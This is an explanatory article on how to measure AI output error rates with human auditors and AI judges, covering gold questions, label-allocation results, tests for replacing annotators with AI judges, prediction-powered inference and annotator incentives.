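With 100 good and 100 bad outputs as gold questions, the standard error for 1,000 single judgments rises from 2.3 to 6.5 points. Nearly all of the increase comes from the good outputs, which receive most of the flags. Using 180 good and 20 bad outputs instead would lower the standard error to 5.3 points.

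Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points. The test's false-alarm rate came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive.

An expert who labels 200 random outputs from the stream will find about 180 good and 20 bad. If the expert is always right, those labels alone estimate the error rate with a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 5.3 points when they are used to correct 1,000 cheaper judgments. So the Rogan-Gladen correction makes most sense for an organisation that has built up thousands of gold questions over many audits. An audit can also combine expert labels with cheaper judgments, as the next section explains for AI judges.

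Old gold questions can distort the estimated error rate if they are easier than the current outputs. Suppose auditors score 90% on the gold questions but only 80% on real answers. They still flag 26% of the real answers, and the formula gives (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 20%, twice the true error rate of 10%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns of a similar problem on platforms where the most widely seen content is also the hardest to judge. Error rates from a convenient test set would then be wrong for that content.

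Mistakes about the false-alarm rate distort the estimated error rate most when bad outputs are rare. If the auditors' real false-alarm rate is 15% but the company believes it is 20%, the corrected error rate comes out at 2.5% instead of 10%. The same five-point mistake about the detection rate changes the estimate by less than one percentage point.

The formula can even give an impossible answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct an AI judge's verdicts on whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one film collection, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. A negative result at least shows that something is wrong with the assumed rates, but an error is harder to notice when the result is a plausible figure such as 2.5%.

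### Comparing two models

Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per item is best when comparing two classifiers on the same items, where each label can score both. An item counts as +1 if only the better classifier agrees with the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if the two give the same answer. The audit picks the better classifier if the total is above zero.

If labels are right 80% of the time, the expected score per item is 60% of the true gap between the classifiers. A majority of three labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the expected score to 79.2% of the gap, or 1.32 times as much. The same money would buy single labels on three times as many items. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so this would reduce the error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which is a bigger improvement than the majority vote gives.

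For labels that are right with probability *q*, the gain from a vote of three is

1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*)

The gain from using three labels per item instead of one is largest when labels are barely better than coin flips, and even then it is only a factor of 1.5. That is never enough to make up for labeling fewer items, and Dorner and Hardt prove a matching inequality for every larger committee.

That argument is not yet a proof, because it compares two upper limits on the chance of picking the wrong classifier, and one limit could be looser than the other. The full proof uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which this chance shrinks as the sample grows. If an item scores +1 with probability *x*, −1 with probability *y* and 0 with probability *z*, each additional item multiplies the chance of error by roughly

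2√(*xy*) + *z*

Suppose auditors must pick the better of two classifiers, which are right 80% and 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, using labels that are right 80% of the time. Labelling three items once each multiplies the chance of picking the worse one by 0.9953, while labelling one item three times multiplies it by 0.9973. This small difference compounds. With 1,500 labels, labelling each item once picks the better classifier about 98% of the time, compared with about 95% when each item gets three labels and the majority decides.

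The theorem guarantees this result only for large enough budgets. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt calculated the exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, and one label per item was consistently best. They conjecture that it is best at any budget, but they had not proved this as of the April 2026 revision of their paper.

### Exceptions to the one-label rule

Dorner and Hardt state several exceptions, including audits that need a classifier's exact error rate rather than a ranking. Single labels give a biased estimate of that rate unless someone corrects it.

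Another case is an audit with expensive items. A company that samples chatbot answers from its own logs gets them almost free, but a hospital might pay for each new scan. By the measure used above, buying three labels per item, each 80% accurate and priced at $2, is better than buying one when an item costs more than about $3.40 before labeling.

The theorem also assumes that labels are at least as accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right. Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 20% of items and the worse one alone on 15%. If labels are right 70% of the time on the first group and 80% on the second, the expected gap is

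0.40 × 0.20 − 0.60 × 0.15 = −0.01

The worse classifier scores one point higher, and a larger sample only makes this wrong result look more certain. Taking the majority of nine labels per item puts the better classifier 1.6 points ahead, although its true lead is five points. The majority vote corrects the ranking only because labels are right more than half the time in both groups.

Dorner and Hardt suggest that collecting a third label only when the first two disagree might make repeated labelling more competitive. With auditors who are right 80% of the time, this would take an average of 2.32 labels per item. By the same rough measure, labelling more items once each is still better, because the 1.32-fold gain in expected score from repeated labelling is worth only 1.74 times as many items (1.32²).

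They advise having several people label a small sample first, using the disagreements to improve the instructions and choose the auditors, and then collecting one label per item for the main test. The first stage should also reveal subjects on which most auditors are wrong, provided someone checks the answers independently.

### Comparing chatbots

The theorem doesn't strictly cover chatbots, because two chatbots give different answers to the same question and each answer needs its own judgment. But the same conclusion holds in the following example. Suppose one chatbot is wrong on 10% of its answers and another on 15%, with independent mistakes, and a company pays for 1,500 judgments of each chatbot by auditors who are right 80% of the time. If one auditor judges each answer, the company identifies the better chatbot about 97% of the time. If it instead takes the majority vote of three auditors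 on each of 500 answers per chatbot, it does so about 94% of the time.

Both chatbots should answer the same questions. Zouhar and colleagues prove that, in their model, this gives the most precise comparison, because a hard question lowers both scores and the effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With the standard deviations used earlier and 300 ratings per chatbot, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points when the chatbots answer the same questions and 2.3 points when they answer different ones.

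When there are many models, the organisation can also save money by collecting fewer ratings of the weak ones. Zouhar and colleagues propose choosing the next model to evaluate with probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With ten models, the leader would receive about 34% of the ratings and the last model about 3%. They prove this allocation is best if scores are equally noisy for every model and the importance of a model's score falls with the square of its rank.

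Correcting each model's error rate takes more care. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how the correction can go wrong when a researcher measures a judge's error rates once and applies them to two models. The paper is about AI judges, but the same algebra applies to people. Suppose auditors wrongly flag 20% of good answers from each of two chatbots, and catch 80% of the first chatbot's errors but only 50% of the second's, which are more fluent.

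| | True error rate | Share flagged | Corrected with shared rates | Corrected with separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First chatbot** | 10% | 26.0% | 10.0% | 10% |
| **Second chatbot** | 15% | 24.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

The raw flags already put the wrong chatbot ahead by 1.5 points, and the shared correction widens that lead to 2.5. The correction magnifies such a mistake more when the detection rate is closer to the false-alarm rate.

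Fiedler found a real case in answers to biology questions. For one AI judge, that gap was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Using the same correction for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Testing auditors on gold questions from each model would avoid this, but it roughly doubles the number of gold questions needed.

### Measuring the spread of opinion

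An organisation that wants to describe the spread of opinion on a comment needs to estimate what share of people would call it toxic, and this takes more raters than finding the majority verdict. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, the standard error of the estimated share is 22 percentage points with five raters, 10 with 25 and 5 with 100.

More comments don't always make up for having few raters. Suppose every comment in a test is one that 60% of people find toxic. One AI model correctly predicts 60%, and another predicts 70%. Each model's score is the average distance, across comments, between its prediction and the share of raters who called the comment toxic.

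| Raters per comment | Average distance, correct model | Average distance, wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 points | 46 points |
| 5 | 17 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 10 points |

With one rater per comment, every observed share is 0% or 100%, and the wrong model scores better because its prediction is closer to the more common answer. Adding comments, even a million, would only make this wrong result more certain. The problem comes partly from the scoring rule. If the test squared each distance before averaging, the correct model would score better on average with any number of raters.

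Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how many ratings each item needs for a reliable comparison of models (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*). They fitted a simulator to collections of real ratings along a scale and used it to generate new raters. They then compared a model that answered just like the raters with one whose answers they had distorted. For many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item were too few for a reliable comparison. With 1,000 items, comparing the models by the average distance between their mean scores and the raters' required at least 25 raters per item, which would cost $50,000 at $2 a rating.

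The best design also depended on how Homan and colleagues scored the models. When they simply counted the items on which each model was closer to the raters, adding items helped more than adding raters. They explain that a small change in an item's average rating usually leaves the same model closer, so extra raters have less noise to remove.

The follow-up, *Forest vs Tree*, did the same for ratings in categories. Pandita and colleagues fitted their simulator to five sets of ratings and tried total budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item. For their main results, they mixed 30% random noise into the second model's response probabilities and looked for the smallest budget at which a test could distinguish the models at the 5% significance level. The table shows that budget and, in brackets, the number of raters per item that gave the strongest result.

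| Ratings | Categories | Matching the most common answer | Matching the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2 | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 3 | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2 | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, first question | 5 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, third question | 12 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

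In four of the five sets, one or two raters per item were best for matching the most common answer, roughly as Dorner and Hardt's theorem would suggest. The fifth set, which had twelve categories, was the exception. In a separate simulation with uneven categories, the best number of raters by the same measure rose from 1 with two categories to 80 with twelve. With twelve possible answers, a single rating is a poor predictor of the most common one. Dorner and Hardt leave open the case of more than two classes.

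The allocations in the right-hand column cover too few items to be used literally in a real audit. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per comment covers only eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 per tweet covers one. Eight comments might be enough to detect a difference in a simulation, but a real audit of that size would miss most of what people post. The best number of raters also depends on the statistical criterion. For the same measure and budgets, Pandita and colleagues got the narrowest confidence intervals with one to eight raters per item. Their results support using more than the customary three to five raters when the spread matters, but they don't establish that 100 raters are better than 20.

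### The same people judge many items

These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person, but in practice a strict rater is strict on every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption by resampling real ratings and tracking who gave them. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Keeping these batches together raised the budget needed to compare models on the most common answer from 500 ratings to 2,500.

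For the chatbot conversations, which every rater had rated, the best number of raters for comparing the spread rose from 40 to 100. Comparing models on the most common answer took 5,000 ratings with 40 raters per conversation, even before the researchers tracked individual raters. The apparent conflict with the one-label rule arises because the simulated models gave as many responses per item as there were raters, whereas Dorner and Hardt's classifiers give one fixed answer per item. Adding raters therefore also added model responses, which made the models' answers steadier as well as the raters'.

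An organisation can reduce the effect of individual auditors' habits by spreading the same number of judgments across more auditors, without collecting more judgments per output. Suppose auditors' flag rates vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If ten auditors judge 100 answers each, the corrected error rate in the running example has a standard error of 3.5 points. If 50 auditors judge 20 answers each, the standard error falls to 2.6 points.

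### Choosing by purpose

Dorner and Hardt assume that there is a correct label and that extra votes help to find it, while the researchers at Google and Rochester aim to measure the whole distribution of votes. So an organisation that can collect 1,000 judgments should get one on each of 1,000 answers if it wants to know which chatbot gets more election dates right. If it wants to know which answers divide people, it might have 20 people judge each of 50 answers.

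To estimate the average share of people who would find a chatbot's answers offensive, the most precise way to use 1,000 judgments is to collect one on each of 1,000 answers, provided that the raters are a fair sample of the public. But the result would be the same whether everyone was offended by the same tenth of the answers or a tenth of people were offended by every answer. An organisation that needs to know both the average and how much people disagree could collect one judgment on most outputs and 20 on a small random subset.

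### Labels for training

Researchers first studied this trade-off for labels that train a model rather than test one. A 2008 paper by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis used simulated labels to train decision trees, a simple kind of classifier. Repeated labels helped most when labels were poor and new examples expensive. When labels were right 60% of the time and an example cost three times as much as a label, using the majority of five labels beat using single labels on seven of eight datasets and tied on the other. When labels were right 80% of the time, new examples were free and training started with 50 examples, getting more examples worked better than repeating labels on the dataset used to illustrate this case. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) extended the 2008 paper.

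Ipeirotis and colleagues also tested which examples to label again. Choosing those with the most divided votes worked badly in the long run, because the spending kept going to the same few examples. If each label is right 60% of the time, a vote of 600 to 400 leaves almost no doubt about the answer, while a unanimous vote of three is right only 77% of the time. They got better results by estimating how likely each majority was to be wrong.

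Later results don't all agree. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study by Chen, Yu and Bowman on fine-tuning language models with realistic label errors. Labeling more examples once each worked better than labeling fewer examples several times, possibly because these models already have a lot of information about the task before fine-tuning and so can learn from imperfect labels.

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained an AI model on cheap, unreliable labels from a smaller model, on correct labels that they assumed cost ten times as much, and on mixtures of the two. When the budget could buy at most 64 correct labels, using only cheap labels worked best. A mixture worked best when it could buy 256 to 512, and using only correct labels worked best from about 1,024. Larger models needed fewer labels, so the switch to correct labels came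 at smaller budgets.

Dorner and Hardt also cite work on how to use repeated labels that have already been collected. Cheng, Asi and Duchi found in 2022 that training on the separate labels can beat training on the majority label, but can fail when the model's assumptions are wrong. Cheng and Duchi showed in 2025 that learning from majority votes can succeed in some cases where learning from the separate labels is impossible.

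## Can an AI judge take over part of the work?

An AI judge, a model that grades another model's outputs, usually costs far less per verdict than a person. An organisation could give it one seat on a committee, replace the whole committee with a panel of AI judges, or have it grade everything while people check a sample. These uses need different evidence. A model may be reliable enough to cast one of a committee's three votes but not to replace all three members, and a judge that is too unreliable for single verdicts can still help estimate an error rate.

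### One seat on the committee

Suppose the company in the running example replaces one of its three auditors with an AI judge. If the AI judge is also right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the auditors' mistakes, the committee's accuracy stays at 89.6%. The auditors' fees fall from $60,000 to $40,000, but the company also has to pay to run the model. It is hard to check whether the model is that good when nobody knows the right answers.

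Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the AI judge with each person it might replace, and use the other auditors as the standard. With auditors A, B and C, the test works like this:

1. Set A aside. For each answer, count how many of B and C gave the same verdict as the AI judge, and how many gave the same verdict as A.
2. Calculate the share of answers on which the AI judge matched at least as many of them as A did, and the share on which A matched at least as many as the AI judge. Ties count towards both shares.
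3. Test whether the AI judge's share is significantly higher than A's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost and effort of using AI.
4. Do the same with B and then C set aside, and correct for running several tests. The AI judge passes if it wins against at least half of the auditors.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They recommend using 50 to 100 items and at least three people, because with two people the test only shows which of them the AI judge resembles more.

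Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the AI judge matches B and C better than A does on 12, A matches them better on 15, and they tie on the other 73. The AI judge then does at least as well as A on 85% of the answers, and A does at least as well as the AI judge on 88%. If A is an expert, the AI judge wins easily. If A is a crowdworker, it doesn't win, because 100 answers are too few to rule out a true deficit of ten points (p ≈ 0.09).

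The allowance can be very generous. If A, B and C are each right with probability *p*, the AI judge is right with probability *q*, and all mistakes are independent, A's expected lead on yes-or-no verdicts is

(2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

If auditors are right 80% of the time and the allowance is 0.2, an AI judge that decides by coin flip will pass given a large enough sample. If expert auditors are right 95% of the time, the judge needs an accuracy of about 73% to pass. An organisation that wants an AI judge as good as its auditors should therefore choose a much smaller allowance and collect more items.

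Lopsided ratings can also make an AI judge look better than it is. In the summaries Narayanan studied, the experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed the test for this quality because it also gave mostly top scores, although its scores across all qualities had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight in such cases.

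### A test for changing committees

The original test requires the same people to judge many of the same items, which crowdworkers often don't do. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, proposed a successor that works with any set of votes. It compares how well a committee agrees with and without the AI judge:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and draw *k* human votes for each.
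2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement corrected for chance.
3. Replace one vote on each item with the AI judge's and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times. The AI judge passes if, in at least 95% of the rounds, it lowers alpha by less than a set margin.

The margin is

0.1 × (3/*k*) × (1 − human alpha)

At an alpha of 0.6, the margin is 0.04 for three auditors and 0.02 for six. It shrinks because one bad vote lowers alpha less in a larger committee. The AI judge belongs to two of the three pairs in a committee of three, but to only five of the 15 pairs in a committee of six. If the margin were fixed, a poor judge could pass by joining a bigger committee.

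In simulations, AI judges that were worse than the people passed less than 5% of the time, whatever the panel size. Extra votes brought only modest gains, so Omar and colleagues recommend three per item. Adding items helped more, and AI judges that were better than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Panel size matters differently in the original test, where an AI judge facing three auditors has only three comparisons to win, so one close comparison can decide the result.

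Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 if each model used its best prompt. The task mattered more than the model. Every model they tried passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments. Only one dataset, of small photographs, allowed a check against known answers. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works, though it comes from a single easy task.

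When people barely agree, the margin is so wide that random answers can pass. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. The auditors in the running example would fall just short, with a kappa (nearly the same measure here) of 0.17. To use the test, the company would need a test set with a larger share of wrong answers.

An AI judge can also pass overall while fitting poorly with a minority. On the 350 chatbot conversations with 123 raters each, four models passed against the whole pool, but only one passed within each of 13 demographic groups. Neither test can detect mistakes that the AI judge shares with people, so a judge that overlooks fluent errors will fit in well with auditors who overlook them too.

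### A committee made only of AI judges

Passing either test justifies giving an AI judge one vote. Three votes from the same model would mostly repeat one another, so an all-AI committee needs different models. The nine AI judges that Kohli compared with people came from seven model families. On his main set of language puzzles, the average correlation between two judges' mistakes was 0.39, which makes the nine judges together equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

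The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the puzzles, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had the same error rates but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. On two other sets of puzzles, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was right only 91% of the time.

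Adding judges or weighting their votes better would hardly have helped. At this correlation, five judges provide 1.96 effective votes, and adding more can't raise that above 2.6. Weighting votes by accuracy, including with Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) ran 32 models on puzzles from the same three collections and found that the number of humans they are worth depends on the target.

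| Target | What 32 AI judges are worth |
|---|---|
| Getting the majority answer right | 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes |
| Matching the spread of human answers | 2.3 to 3.8 people |
| Making varied mistakes | 4.2 to 6.5 people |

To assess how well the AI panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, Li and colleagues measured the squared distance between the panel's split of votes and the split among 100 people. A random sample of *m* people would also differ from the true split, by an average squared distance of *J*/*m*, where *J* is larger when opinion is more divided. The panel is equivalent to the number of people whose sample would have the same average error. By this measure, an unlimited number of similar judges would match at most four people, so AI panels are a poor substitute for the large groups of raters needed to study disagreement.

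The figures for varied mistakes are higher because they count how many different directions the judges' errors take. Judges can err in many directions and still be far from people on average, so variety alone doesn't make a panel accurate, but it does help in choosing members. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with weaker but less similar models. This raised the variety score by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

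Two effective votes may still be enough if the judges are accurate. One AI judge that is right 92% of the time is more accurate than a majority vote of three independent auditors who are each right 80% of the time. So an organisation would usually learn more from testing its best judge on the errors it cares about than from adding a tenth model.

### Grading everything and checking a sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI verdicts. An AI judge might, for example, catch 85% of wrong answers but also flag 5% of right ones.

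1. The AI judge grades all 10,000 answers and flags 13% of them.
2. An expert judges 200 of the answers, chosen at random, and finds 24 wrong, or 12%.
3. On those same 200 answers, the AI judge flagged 29, or 14.5%, which is 2.5 points more than the expert.
4. The company subtracts 2.5 points from 13% and reports an error rate of 10.5%.

The true rate is 10%. The expert's sample happened to contain too many wrong answers, which the company can suspect because the AI judge flagged a larger share of answers in the sample than overall. The correction gives the right rate on average, however biased the AI judge is, as long as the sample is random. The expert should not see the AI's verdicts before judging, because they could sway the expert's own.

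A poor AI judge can make the estimate less precise than the expert's labels alone, because its random mistakes add noise. A later version of the method, PPI++, therefore gives the AI judge a weight, λ:

estimate = expert's rate in the sample + λ × (AI's overall rate − AI's rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the AI judge. The table shows the standard error of the estimate, in percentage points, with 200 expert labels.

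| AI judge | Expert alone | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 85%, wrongly flags 5% | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 20% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

With the best weight, the better judge makes 200 expert labels as informative as about 400. But the company has to estimate that weight from the same labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which estimating the weight added substantial uncertainty when there were few labels. Kohli also cites a proof by Dorner and others that no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

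### Is the AI judge worth its cost?

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues compared two ways to measure a model's error rate. In a direct audit, people judge a random sample of the model's outputs. In an assisted audit, people label some outputs to measure the AI judge's detection and false-alarm rates, and the AI judge grades many more. The Rogan-Gladen correction then uses those rates to estimate the model's error rate from the share of outputs the judge flags.

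The AI judge's raw accuracy is a poor guide to which audit is cheaper. In the running example, an AI judge that passes every answer is 90% accurate but provides no information about the error rate. The cost comparison depends on the gap between the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*, because the correction divides by that gap.

If π is the error rate and *s* is the share of outputs the AI judge flags, the condition for savings depends on two quantities:

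*A* = [(1 − π)√(*f*(1 − *f*)) + π√(*d*(1 − *d*))]² / (*d* − *f*)²

*D* = *s*(1 − *s*) / (*d* − *f*)²

*A* measures the uncertainty that comes from the human labels, and *D* the uncertainty that comes from grading a limited number of outputs. If AI verdicts were free, the assisted audit would need fewer human labels whenever *A* is less than π(1 − π). If an AI verdict costs *r* times as much as a human label, the assisted audit is cheaper when

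(√*A* + √(*rD*))² < π(1 − π)

The label efficiency is the number of human labels a direct audit needs for each one an assisted audit needs, and it equals π(1 − π) divided by *A*. For an AI judge with the 80% and 20% rates of the running example, it is about 0.20, so the assisted audit would need five times as many human labels. For the judge that catches 85% and wrongly flags 5%, it is 1.07, so the assisted audit would need about 7% fewer.

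Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairs of a judge and a judged model. They used the answer keys in place of human labels. Six of the 56 pairs needed fewer labels than a direct audit on MMLU-Pro, a text-only test, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers correctly, but its label efficiency was 0.25. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate. The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of those answers correctly and had a label efficiency of 1.45, which means 31% fewer labels.

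Because AI verdicts cost money, the six pairs save money only if a human label costs more than $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55, depending on the pair. At $2 a label, four of the pairs would save money. Real savings would be smaller, because these figures leave out the cost of finding enough wrong outputs to measure the detection rate.

In another respect, the comparison underestimates AI judges. The assisted audit uses human labels only to measure the AI judge, not to estimate the error rate directly. Prediction-powered inference with a good weight uses them for both. For the judge that catches 85% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, it saves about half of the labels instead of 7%. The result of six in 56 is therefore stronger evidence against this correction than against AI judges in general.

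### Sampling by stated confidence

Choi and colleagues also tested a way to improve a direct audit without an AI judge. They had each model state its confidence in every answer, grouped the answers by confidence, and had people check a random sample from each group. They then weighted each group's measured accuracy by its share of all answers. This works even if the model is overconfident, because the accuracy figures come from the human checks.

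How the labels are divided among the bands greatly affects the error of the estimated accuracy. With 200 labels for GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every band got the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when each band got labels in proportion to its size. Confidence was very uneven, so the bands differed greatly in size, and equal numbers put most of the labels in small bands and left too few for the large ones.

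The difference between 4.56 for equal numbers and 2.46 for proportional sampling overstates the value of knowing the model's confidence. A simple random sample of 200 answers would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so sampling equal numbers did worse than ignoring confidence. Proportional sampling was about as precise as 250 random labels, a modest gain that costs almost nothing if the model already reports its confidence. Checking only the low-confidence answers would miss the errors the model made confidently.

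### AI judges and physicians

Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, but much medical work doesn't, so researchers compare AI judges with clinicians, who often disagree with one another.

The comparison most favourable to AI judges comes from a South African hospital. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), panels of two specialists agreed on a reference diagnosis for each of 300 cases and then scored an AI model's diagnosis from 1 to 5. A jury of three AI models scored the same diagnoses against the reference. For diagnostic accuracy, the jury's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the panels' scores, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel. For clinical reasoning, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.31.

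The jury's advantage is less certain than it looks because the second panel scored only 30 cases, so its true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66. The two were close on weighted kappa, which also reflects how far apart the scores are. The jury had 0.44 and the second panel 0.41 on diagnosis, and 0.33 and 0.32 on patient safety. Neither the jury nor the second panel saw the patient records that the first panels had read. The jury was also about one point stricter than the panels on average, and the researchers needed 330 human scores to adjust for this. Still, even an AI jury that only equals a second panel is attractive, because a panel costs about $40 per case.

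*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found that its AI judges were too lenient. Afrasyab deleted half of the user's last message in medical conversations and checked whether four chatbots admitted that information was missing. On a sample of 50 replies, four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%. One independent clinician approved 52% and the other 70%, so the judges' leniency is clear only against the stricter clinician.

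If the stricter clinician was right, GPT-5.5 caught seven of the 24 overconfident replies and raised one false alarm, while Grok 4.3 caught 15 and raised two. By Choi and colleagues' formula, even an audit using Grok would need almost twice as many clinician labels as a direct audit. Pooling the four judges did not solve the problem, since the stricter clinician rejected eight of the 31 replies they had all approved. GPT-5.5 also rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the other three judges averaged 30% on the same replies, though part of that difference came from GPT-5.5's general leniency. The sample was small and some of the deletions were clumsy, but the judges and clinicians differed more on the replies where the deletion had worked as intended.

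An AI judge's measured agreement with physicians can depend on which physician the researchers choose. Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, had two physicians check 100 of an AI judge's verdicts on answers about health records. The judge's kappa with the physician who applied a strict standard was 0.957, which is close to perfect, but the other physician applied a more lenient standard. The definition of agreement also matters. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) reports that an AI judge matched the consensus of three senior physicians on every verdict about diagnostic accuracy. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) reports agreement on 23 to 26 of 30 assessments, depending on the quality scored, but it counts any two scores within two points on a ten-point scale as agreeing, so two raters who always gave scores between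 7 and 9 would always count as agreeing.

The AI judges in Bassett's and Basu's studies compared each output with an answer that clinicians had already written, while Afrasyab's had to decide for themselves how much caution was enough. A reference answer probably makes the judge's task much easier, although there are too few studies here to prove it. Experts still have to write the reference answers, but each one can be reused. In the South African study, each reference diagnosis was used to grade ten AI models and the hospital's own diagnosis.

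## How can auditors be paid and checked so that they work carefully?

People still supply the labels used to test and correct an AI judge, but organisations usually pay them per label, which rewards haste. At the running example's $2 per judgment, an auditor who passes every answer after ten seconds earns $720 an hour and is still right 90% of the time. The company might notice that this auditor never flags anything, but counting flags would not expose someone who flags 26% of the answers at random, because an honest auditor flags just as many.

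An employer can see an auditor's verdict but not how carefully the auditor reached it. It usually can't judge auditors by later results either. Liu and colleagues, in the study that modelled careless judgments as coin flips, point out that AI companies pool many people's labels, often with AI-generated data, before they train a model. The company therefore can't tell from a disappointing model whose labels were bad.

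The employer can instead check some of the work and make part of the pay depend on the result. For this to change anyone's behaviour, care has to pay for itself:

bonus × (chance of earning it with care − chance without care) > cost of taking care

The cost is mostly the auditor's time. A large bonus does nothing if careless people earn it almost as often as careful ones.

### Gold questions

Suppose an auditor judges a batch of 100 answers, and judging them carefully takes an extra $50 worth of time. The batch contains two gold questions, whose right answers the employer already knows, and the auditor earns a bonus for getting both right. A careful auditor who is right 80% of the time has a 64% chance of earning the bonus, and one who flips coins has a 25% chance. Careful work therefore raises the chance by 39 percentage points, so the bonus has to exceed $50 / 0.39, or about $128, to make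 the extra time worthwhile for the auditor.

With ten gold questions and a pass mark of seven, the careful auditor passes 88% of the time and the coin-flipper 17%. A bonus of about $71 is now enough. Careful auditors usually collect the bonus, so the employer can offset most of it by lowering the basic pay.

The share of bad outputs among the gold questions also matters. If one in ten is bad, as in the running example, an auditor who passes everything scores nine out of ten and gets the bonus. If half are bad, the same auditor scores five out of ten and doesn't get the bonus.

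In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested what kind of gold question works best. They recruited 90 annotators on Prolific, an online research platform, and gave each nine tasks. In each task, the annotator had to choose the safer of two AI answers to a risky request. Two of the nine tasks were gold questions, and annotators who got both right received a bonus of half their basic pay.

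For 45 of the annotators, the two gold questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same questions with an added line identifying each as an attention check and giving the response to select. The researchers then compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining seven tasks.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
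|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like ordinary work | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Obvious attention check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic gold questions separated good annotators from poor ones more sharply than the attention checks did. This makes sense because annotators have to do the actual task to pass realistic questions reliably, whereas someone who is skimming can notice and follow an attention check's instruction, then go back to guessing.

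The evidence is thin, though. The two gaps differ by about four points, which is less than a third of one question per person. With 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also offered everyone the bonus, so it shows how well the questions screened people, not whether the money made anyone more careful.

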